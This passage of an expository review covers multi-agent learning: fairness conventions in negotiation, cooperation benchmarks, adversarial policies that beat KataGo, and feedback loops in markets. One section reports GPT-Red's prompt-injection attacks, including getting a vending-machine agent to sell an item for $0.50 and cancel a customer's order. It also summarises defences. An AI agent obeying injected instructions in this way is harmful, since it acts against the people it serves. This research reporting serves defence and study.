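A developer who wants the largest total reward will train an agent to choose the first concert, while one who cares most about the worse-off player will train it to choose the second. Maximising the product of the two rewards, as the mathematician John Nash proposed, leads to the coin. Each choice is defensible, but if one agent follows the first principle and its partner follows the second, they go to different concerts and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It can occur even when both agents are competent, are trying to agree and would cooperate perfectly with copies of themselves.

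The purchasing agent can have the same problem. Suppose the €110 crate costs its seller €60. Any price in between benefits both sides, and the total gain is €50. The buyer's developers trained the purchasing agent to split the gain equally, which gives a price of €85. The seller's agent learned that a fair price is cost plus 50%, or €90. If neither gives way, the €5 difference prevents the sale and they lose the €50 gain.

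A negotiator needs to know more than which convention its counterpart uses. If the buyer learns that a seller expects to make the first offer, it can let the seller do so without losing anything. But if it learns that the seller considers €90 fair, it still doesn't know whether it should pay €90, or whether the seller would take €87 if pressed. The buyer also cannot see the seller's costs, and a seller that would lose money below €90 may send exactly the same messages as one that merely prefers €90.

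Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Such policies increased cooperation in their experiments, but some failures remained because of a trade-off. A buyer that accepts any principle the seller names reaches more deals, but it also overpays any seller that names whichever principle is most profitable. If the buyer insists on its own principle instead, it avoids this but loses deals with sellers who merely have a different sense of fairness. When sellers' policies are fixed, each risk depends on how many sellers of each kind the buyer meets.

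### Testing with strangers in mixed-motive games

Melting Pot tests agents by keeping a game's substrate but replacing their co-players with strangers. Its games include mixed-motive, purely competitive and purely cooperative ones. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In visitor mode, the background players outnumber the focal agents, which have to fit in with their habits. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. Another mode fills every place with copies of one focal policy to test what happens if everyone behaves that way.

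The purchasing agent would be a visitor if one company used it in a market full of other programs, and a resident if most companies in the trade used it and competed for the same goods. Good results in one mode do not guarantee good results in the other. One buyer that reserves more stock than it needs does little harm, but a market full of such buyers could run short.

The first version of Melting Pot, from 2021, had 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, along with "prosocial" versions that shared all rewards among the players. In two games about coordination, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but came closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, and unfamiliar defectors exploited them. But in a game where players must clean a shared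 river for food to grow, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

Melting Pot uses the same substrate in training and testing, so it isolates the effect of unfamiliar co-players well. Its background players have finished training and follow fixed policies, while the focal agents can react during a game but cannot update their weights. The benchmark therefore measures a first encounter with unfamiliar co-players, not what happens when the two sides keep learning from each other.

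The main score also doesn't measure what happens to the background players. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which this mattered. Teams submitted agents for four substrates, and the organisers tested the agents on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best existing baseline. The winning team hand-wrote rules for each game, including rules for telling its own agents from the background players.

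High-scoring agents often left the background players with poor results. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory. The two best teams did very well in some games and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked the teams game by game and measured every player's welfare. They also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the teams' practice scenarios.

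Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score*. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used these labels and the scores to estimate each entry's chance of success when a given ability was needed and when none was. The highest-scoring entries stood out mainly when no social ability was needed, and some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The labels were too sparse for precise estimates, and their model predicted some entries poorly. Still, a developer who ranked purchasing agents by average profit could similarly make the mistake of choosing the one that does best with easy sellers.

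The organisers' next competition, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, used language models and ran on Concordia, a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program decides what follows from each player's actions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results. The competition had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same 9-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 2, and the teams wrote the code around it, such as a memory or a procedure for calculating payoffs.

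The five substrates included one in which merchants haggled over the price of fruit, one in which workers decided whether to strike, and one in which villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The organisers wrote background players based on common human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. They then tested the agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

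The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

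We cannot tell from these figures how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar co-players, because the organisers also changed the time, the place and the number of players between development and testing. Several participants reported much higher scores during development, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The figures also describe only one small model from 2024, which sometimes produced no relevant output. Today's far stronger models might do much better, but the results leave open whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners would also shrink.

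### Training with varied partners

If an agent fails with strangers because it has met too few kinds of partner, an obvious remedy is to train it with more kinds. Knott and colleagues tried this in 2021 with two kinds of simulated cook: neural networks that imitated recorded human games, and planning programs with human-like limitations, such as slow reactions and short-sighted plans.

Training with a population of 20 imitators, instead of a single one, improved both the unit-test scores and the average reward. Training with a population of planners usually made no difference or made the results worse. The planners differed from one another much more than the imitators did, which the researchers suspected made the learning problem too hard. Enlarging the planner population to as many as 500 helped, but slowly. The more recent finding by Hedayatian and colleagues that their most diverse population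 led to worse coordination fits this pattern.

Training with a mixed population of ten imitators and ten planners gave the highest average reward with unfamiliar partners. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the test partners were also ten imitators and ten planners. On the unit tests, which used different partners, training with the mixed population worked about as well as training with imitators alone. The gain therefore seems to have extended to new partners of familiar types, with little sign that it extended to other types.

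Another approach is to search for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. A simple search of this kind fails in a cooperative game. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They get 1 point if they choose sides that let them pass, 0 if they collide, and −1 if one of them parks across the corridor. A training partner that aims to minimise the other robot's score will always park. The other robot then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call the partner's behaviour self-sabotage.

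Their remedy is to allow only rational partners, meaning those whose policy would be the best response to at least one policy the agent might have. This rules out parking, which is never the best response. Choosing the left side is the best response to some robots, so it remains allowed, even if the robot in training can pass only on the right. Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, finds such partners by giving each one a helper program called a manipulator. The partner learns only to score as well as it can with its manipulator. The manipulator changes its own play so that what the partner learns will expose the agent's weaknesses. After training, the developers discard the manipulators.

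One version of the method trains a pair of agents to score well with copies of themselves and as badly with each other as rational play allows. In Overcooked, agents trained this way cooperated much better with strangers than self-play agents did. When they played the cook who receives ingredients, they worked almost perfectly with every partner in the comparison, including unfamiliar agents trained by other methods. In the more complicated kitchens, they also scored well above self-play agents, though not perfectly.

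The version that did so well in Overcooked coped poorly with unfamiliar partners in one variant of a second game, where two players collect coloured coins without seeing each other and gain if their colours match. It scored 0.98 in training, but only 0.25 with partners that another variant of the method had selected to expose its weaknesses, compared with 0.16 for self-play. Two other versions, which had trained directly with such difficult but rational partners, scored 0.72 and 0.84 in the same test. An agent that adjusts well to partners it can watch may therefore still do badly with unfamiliar partners it cannot see.

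Lauffer and colleagues applied the version that did well in Overcooked only to cooperative games. It took about three times as long as the same algorithm without manipulators, and they have no proof that its partners will always end up rational. The rationality rule would also help the purchasing agent less. A seller that refuses every price below €109 is responding optimally to a buyer that always offers €109, so the rule allows it. The rule excludes pointless obstruction in Overcooked, but it would allow nearly every kind of hard bargainer in haggling, so the developers would still have to decide which kinds the buyer is likely to meet.

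In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks with memory against a varied pool of opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In half its games, a network faced another network that was also learning. In the other half, it faced a simple fixed player, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these five probabilities at random. The networks received no information about which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the opponent's moves.

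The networks learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed players, the networks ended up defecting. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed players but told each network whom it was facing. Further experiments supported an explanation in steps:

1. Varied opponents force a network to identify each one and adapt to it during the game.
2. This adaptability makes the network open to pressure, because an opponent can influence its later moves by rewarding or punishing earlier ones.
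3. When two such networks meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and later training reinforces the result.

A network that is given its opponent's identity does not need to adapt during play, so the process never starts. The last step was less reliable with one of the two training algorithms. When the researchers tested it separately, some pairs returned to defection.

Alexander Meulemans, a co-author of the paper, told VentureBeat that companies should train their agents with a similar mixed pool, varying the co-players' instructions, weights or policies. According to the article, this produces strategies that work with new partners. The paper supports a narrower conclusion. Its networks adapted quickly to particular fixed players, but these came from the same family as the ones in training. The fixed players remembered only the previous round, and the only opponents with a longer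 memory were other networks trained in the same study. The researchers report no tests with language models or in another game.

Even within that family, random sampling rarely produces some important players. Tit-for-tat sets each of the five probabilities to 0 or 1, and a random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming within 0.1 of all five. Yet AI players in *Playing Against the Machine* named tit-for-tat about half the time. To prepare the purchasing agent for real sellers, developers would do better to include the strategies those sellers are known to use, and then test the agent on types they deliberately left out.

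Adapting to unfamiliar co-players also carries a risk. When Weis and colleagues stopped training one of their adaptive networks and trained a new network against it, the new network learned to take the larger share of the rewards.

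## Opponents that learn the system's weaknesses

An unfamiliar co-player may do something the focal agent handles badly, but only by chance, whereas a co-player that learns from the focal agent can find such a weakness and exploit it every time.

Suppose the purchasing agent responds sensibly to all but one of 10,000 patterns of offers, and that one makes it pay whatever the seller asks. If ordinary sellers produce all the patterns equally often, the fault will appear in about one in 10,000 negotiations and hardly affect the average profit. But a seller's agent that has discovered the pattern will use it in every negotiation. The average depends on how often each failure occurs, and a learning opponent changes that frequency.

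*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares random and targeted interference with game-playing agents trained by self-play. Its adversary removes some of the agent's legal moves. No seller could do that, so the comparison with haggling is loose. Targeted removal had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in one with 5,531 states.

### Exploitability and non-transitive games

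An average score can reveal little about a player, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. No policy can guarantee a higher average, so 0 is the value of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent's exploitability as how far above that value its best possible opponent can score on average.

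| Policy | Average against random players | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | Always paper | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | Always paper | 0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | Any | 0 |

In the middle row, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for a net gain of 0.25 per round. These policies would all get the same score on average in a tournament against random players, although one of them loses every round to an opponent that has learned how it plays.

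Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for anyone to calculate an agent's exploitability exactly. Researchers instead freeze the agent, which they call the victim, and train an opponent against it. This opponent, called an adversarial policy, follows the ordinary rules but learns only to beat the victim. Its success sets a lower limit on the victim's exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

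The opponent's task is much easier when the victim's policy is frozen, because the averaging step that gave P_μ then turns the game into a single-agent environment with fixed dynamics. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which presents an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, uses a small network to find good responses to frozen versions of that agent. The responses won about one unit per round against an early version, and would have won two if every bid had succeeded. They won less against later versions, so self-play made this agent harder to exploit.

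Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive, because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock. This keeps the two learners in Papoudakis and colleagues' example cycling. Remembering every past opponent does not solve the problem. If past opponents all played either rock or scissors, an agent that always plays rock will never have lost, but the next opponent can play paper and win every round. In a larger game, an agent can also beat every past opponent and lose to the next one, and an opponent that learns from the agent will tend towards strategies that past opponents did not use.

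There were reasons to expect very strong players to be harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised forms of self-play reach a Nash equilibrium, which means zero exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game, where each side's gain is the other's loss. They also cite a 2020 argument that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

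In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits." Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version, using 4,096 visits per move, was already much stronger than the best human players.

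Researchers trained adversaries against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use.

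The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack on the protected program, it produced an adversary with a quite different method. This "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected program playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary program at 4,096 visits.

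More search helped KataGo only moderately. The cyclic adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of another 50 when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The same adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Go therefore remains non-transitive even at superhuman strength, and the adversary is not simply a better Go player than KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

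Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited either weakness. The cyclic method was easy to reuse once it had been found. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

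### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring pattern. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

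Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others, and trained new adversaries against each. The table gives their main results, starting with the undefended program. Relative compute is the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim. They estimate that the original attack used 10%, lower than the earlier estimate of 14%.

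| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Relative compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New non-cyclic | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
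| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| New architecture | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary, but it did lose to a retrained one that used the same basic cyclic method. Another adversary, trained from a checkpoint that did not yet use that method, found a new weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developers added positions from both attacks, but Tseng and colleagues still trained a cyclic adversary that won most of its games against the May 2024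 version.

**Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In iterated adversarial training, the two sides take turns to learn. Each round had two steps:

1. The victim trained until its win rate against the current adversary stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
2. The adversary trained against the improved victim until it won most games at a set level of search or used up its computing budget.

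Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained against. With at least 16 visits, it could typically beat all the earlier adversaries too. The last adversary still beat the last victim in most games at 4,096 visits. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate victims also succeeded, although its win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. All these adversaries used rings of slightly different shapes. A human player can defend against each variation by capturing the stones inside the ring, but the victims did not generalise from one to the next.

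The training also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 program beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

**New architecture.** KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary had never trained against a transformer but still won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The relative compute of 467% looks high because the transformer was a small system and the figure includes the original adversary's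 training. Retraining alone took less computing power than training the transformer.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power, but none of the three defences withstood an adversary trained specifically against it. They suspect that self-play is at fault, since it provides only one opponent, which has the same strengths and blind spots as the system. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds and took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They suggest producing varied attacks with less computing power, for example through relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker does not have to construct a complete input.

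### Robust game agents since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In games that started from 24 openings already containing a ring, the original adversary won 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The researchers trained no new adversary, so their result shows resistance to a known attack, which KataGo's developers had also achieved.

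The KataGo project moved its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. According to its website, its strength ratings come from games between a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". There seems to be no published test of these networks against newly trained adversaries, so it is unclear whether current versions of KataGo still have the cyclic weakness.

A person has since beaten KataGo by studying it for months, though only with a head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1 in July with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, Shin describes losing every practice game against a similar program at first and then winning more often. Shin's plan was to avoid fights and settle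 the game late. Shin also said that clever moves could no longer lure AI into mistakes, as they could in 2016. The match therefore provides little evidence about the cyclic weakness, but it does show that a learner can gain on a much stronger opponent through practice.

Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the program's second move in the first game was so unusual that Shin said it made a month of preparation useless.

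Training against many opponents can make an agent harder to exploit. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with two-player methods, including a league of varied opponents, were mostly less exploitable than an agent trained alone.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent effort of this kind, in which OpenAI trained an attacker and several defending language models at the same time. The attacker attempted prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, in order to hijack the agent. Attackers trained against a fixed model mainly learned to beat that model. When both sides learned together, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender, which is closer to steady improvement than to a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

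OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In a test scenario kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against the new model. GPT-5.6 was less robust on the hardest attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had held back, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved".

The Go experiments suggest another reason to be cautious about the 4%. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. During the test, it could try attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but the test did not include an attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6. Tseng and colleagues' defended Go programs also did well until researchers trained an opponent specifically against them.

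*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a similar partial success in defending a language model against attempts to obtain harmful answers. Training an attacker and a defender together reduced the success rates of three existing attack methods, each of which adapts to its target, from 45–62% to 7–25%.

### Would sellers have the same advantages?

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go programs are far stronger than people, that an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and that Go is adversarial by nature, so playing well and resisting attack need not conflict. These features should have favoured the defender. A purchasing agent is worse off in all three respects. Its counterparts can write anything, and if it is suspicious enough to resist every trick, it will also lose honest deals.

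The attackers in Go also had advantages. They could play as many games as their computing resources allowed against a copy of the program that never changed, and could query its network to see what it would do in any position. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They mention another team's attack on a replica of AlphaZero, an earlier self-play program, which won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, but that attack was also in Go.

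A seller can practise in the same way if the buyer's agent is a commercial product, by buying a copy and running a million private negotiations against it. If the buyer's company built the agent and keeps it on its own servers, the seller can learn only from real negotiations, which are slow and cost money when an experiment fails.

An attack can succeed even when the attacker has limited access to the system. The researcher who learned the cyclic method from game records needed no access to the bot's network. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses the record of earlier hands to learn to exploit weak opponents during a match, although its opponents were simple hand-written policies in small games. An attacker can also practise on a simulation of the target. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's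 office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

A Go player gains from any mistake it can cause its opponent to make, but a seller gains only from mistakes that earn it more money. In the example of the crate that costs the seller €60 and is worth €110 to the buyer, a trick that raises the price from €85 to €105 earns the seller another €20. A trick that makes the buyer walk away costs the seller its profit on the sale, so the seller would have no use for it, though a rival buyer might.

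A trick is worth more when more companies use the same agent. If one buyer orders 1,000 crates a year, a trick that gains €20 per crate is worth €20,000 a year. If 500 such buyers use the same agent, it is worth €10 million a year, which could pay for a lot of practice.

Developers can limit the damage with a fixed rule, such as never paying more than €110. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, notes that the attacker "always moves last" against a deployed defence. The most robust defences it tested restricted the sources of the values that an agent passes to its tools, such as the account number for a payment, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

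A price cap ensures that the buyer never loses money on a crate, but it does not secure any of the €50 gain. Exploitability is of limited use here. In a zero-sum game, a policy with zero exploitability guarantees its player the value of the game. In haggling, no buyer can guarantee a gain above zero against every possible seller, because a seller can always refuse to deal, so an agent that walked out of every negotiation would do as well by this standard as any other.

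Regular updates would mean that opponents no longer had a fixed agent to study. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an adversary is still learning, and their figures are somewhat encouraging, since finding each attack took far more resources than learning to beat it. A seller might spend months developing a trick that stops working after the next update, much as one unexpected move spoiled Shin's preparation.

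But the developers must first notice the trick. KataGo's defeats were obvious, whereas a buyer that doesn't know the seller's costs sees only a completed purchase when it pays €105. The updates must also preserve defences against earlier tricks. The victims in Tseng and colleagues' experiments kept beating earlier adversaries, probably because their training data still included games from every round. A purchasing agent trained only on last month's negotiations could become vulnerable again to a trick from last year.

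Updating on real negotiations also gives sellers some control over the training data. A group of sellers could refuse every offer below €100 for a month, which would train the buyer to stop making such offers, and then profit from its higher bids.

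## When the deployed system changes how others behave

Other agents can adapt to a system without trying to exploit it. If a large company starts buying through the purchasing agent, honest sellers will adjust too. They may restock just before the day it usually orders, or raise their opening prices because it always asks for a discount.

Trivedi and colleagues use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for cases where deploying a policy π changes the dynamics or the reward, which they write as P_π(s'|s,a) ≠ P(s'|s,a) or R_π(s,a) ≠ R(s,a).

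They measure the damage by the difference between two expected total rewards:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the reward under the historical dynamics, and J_deploy is the reward under the dynamics that deployment produces. In the example of the €110 crate, the €80 bid had an expected gain of €21 in training and €3 in deployment. This €18 gap would be the same whether the seller had always been strict or had become strict after seeing many €80 bids. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how the seller would have behaved if the company had never deployed the agent.

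### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

Feedback between agents can get out of hand even if none of them learns. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that each seller was setting its price from the other's. Once a day, the first seller changed its price to 0.9983 times the second's. Some hours later, the second changed its price to 1.270589 times the first's. One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

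0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The prices rose by 26.8% a day, doubling in just under three days. Soon after noticing the listings, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles multiplied that by 6.7, to the peak in the article's title. After somebody noticed, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23 and the second's followed to $134.97. Under the same rules, the prices would have taken about 51 days to return to the peak.

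Each rule makes sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that the second did not own the book and planned to buy a copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed to charge more than its rival. Against a competitor that always charges $100, the first rule sets a price of $99.83, the second sets a price of $127.06, and neither price changes again. A developer who tested either rule against fixed prices would have found nothing wrong. But when one seller undercuts by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% by the other makes both prices grow without limit.

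### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, feedback between trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices, most of which reversed within about half an hour. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the US regulators for futures and securities. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote much of it and add their own analysis of the trading records. The staffs' account runs roughly as follows:

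1. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed some of these contracts, along with other buyers.
3. High-frequency traders then passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth. In a passage that Mother Jones (2010) reprints, the staffs call this a "hot-potato" effect. It raised the trading volume, and a program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells faster when the volume rises, even if nobody new is buying.
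4. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The buy orders waiting in the market shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back where it had started.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where this happened, disputed the emphasis on the selling program. It said that the program made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. It also pointed to bad news from Europe. These figures don't rule out the program as a cause, because it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Over the same period, investors who were reducing their positions sold 30,000 more contracts than were bought by investors who were building theirs up. The program's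 method is also in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a data company's claim that the program never placed orders for immediate execution, and a study that found half its orders were of that kind.

The role of high-frequency traders is also unsettled. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2011 draft that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 draft, they wrote that the traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the abstract of the final version, they report only that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The traders who acted as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

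If the pattern really did not change, high-frequency traders followed their usual rules in a market that had become very unusual. The crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can create conditions nobody prepared them for, but we can infer little from it about programs that learn.

### Models that change what they predict

The theory of performative prediction, introduced in 2020, deals with models that affect the data they are meant to predict. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, for example, drivers take that road and it fills up.

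A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss, or error, on the data that results from deploying it. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. A stable model can fail to be optimal, because deploying another model might produce data that is easier to predict.

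*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) summarises when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. The standard condition is ρ = εβ/γ < 1, where ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the data respond weakly enough, each retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

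A strong response can prevent this. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half, and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, so a model that retrains on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several learners, where each learner's data depend on everyone's models. A set of models is performatively stable if each one is optimal for the data that results when all of them are deployed. This differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which each learner also accounts for how changing its own model would change its data.

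### How an eleventh company can upset a market

A simplified example shows how learners that cause no trouble individually can become unstable together. Suppose sellers discount their crates on Fridays to clear unsold stock, and n companies use purchasing agents that forecast the discount. The larger the discount an agent expects, the more orders it holds back for Friday. Sellers then have less stock to clear and offer a smaller discount. If θᵢ is company i's forecast and θ₀ is the discount when nobody waits for it, the actual discount is

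θ₀ − λ(θ₁ + … + θₙ)

where λ measures each company's influence. Every week, each agent compares its forecast with the actual discount and moves a fraction η of the way towards it. If all the agents start with the same forecast θ, the calculation takes four steps:

1. The actual discount is θ₀ − Lθ, where L = nλ is the companies' combined influence.
2. Each agent's next forecast is θ + η(θ₀ − Lθ − θ).
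3. The forecast stays the same only if it equals θ₀/(1+L). This is the performatively stable forecast, and it is exactly right.
4. If the forecast is d euros away from that value, next week it will be (1 − η(1+L))·d euros away.

The forecasts settle if the multiplier 1 − η(1+L) lies between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.3 and η = 0.5, the results are:

| Companies | Combined influence, L | Weekly multiplier | €1 deviation after ten weeks |
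|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | less than €0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | less than €0.01 |
| 9 | 2.7 | −0.85 | €0.20 |
| 10 | 3.0 | −1.00 | €1.00 |
| 11 | 3.3 | −1.15 | €4.05 |

A negative multiplier means that the agents overshoot. When they expect too large a discount, they hold too many orders until Friday, the discount is smaller than they forecast, and they all lower their forecasts too far. With nine companies the swings die out, but with eleven they grow. The agents of the first nine companies have not changed, and a developer who tested any of them alone would have seen a multiplier of 0.35.

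Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges when a combined measure of all the learners' sensitivity, also written ρ, is below 1. In this example, ρ equals nλ. If every agent moved all the way to the latest discount (η = 1), three companies would settle and four would not, as the condition suggests. With η = 0.5, nine companies settle although ρ is 2.7, so the condition can be too strict for agents that update in smaller steps.

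### From growing swings to chaos

The example is a stripped-down version of the model that Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analyse. They have in mind hedge funds that forecast prices and move them by trading, with each fund's influence depending on its capital. They prove two results that seem to conflict:

- For any given amount of influence, the models converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough, under some technical conditions.
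- For any given learning rate, the models behave chaotically if their combined influence is large enough.

The safe learning rate shrinks as the deployed system's influence on others grows. A rate low enough to be safe in today's market may be too high after more funds enter it.

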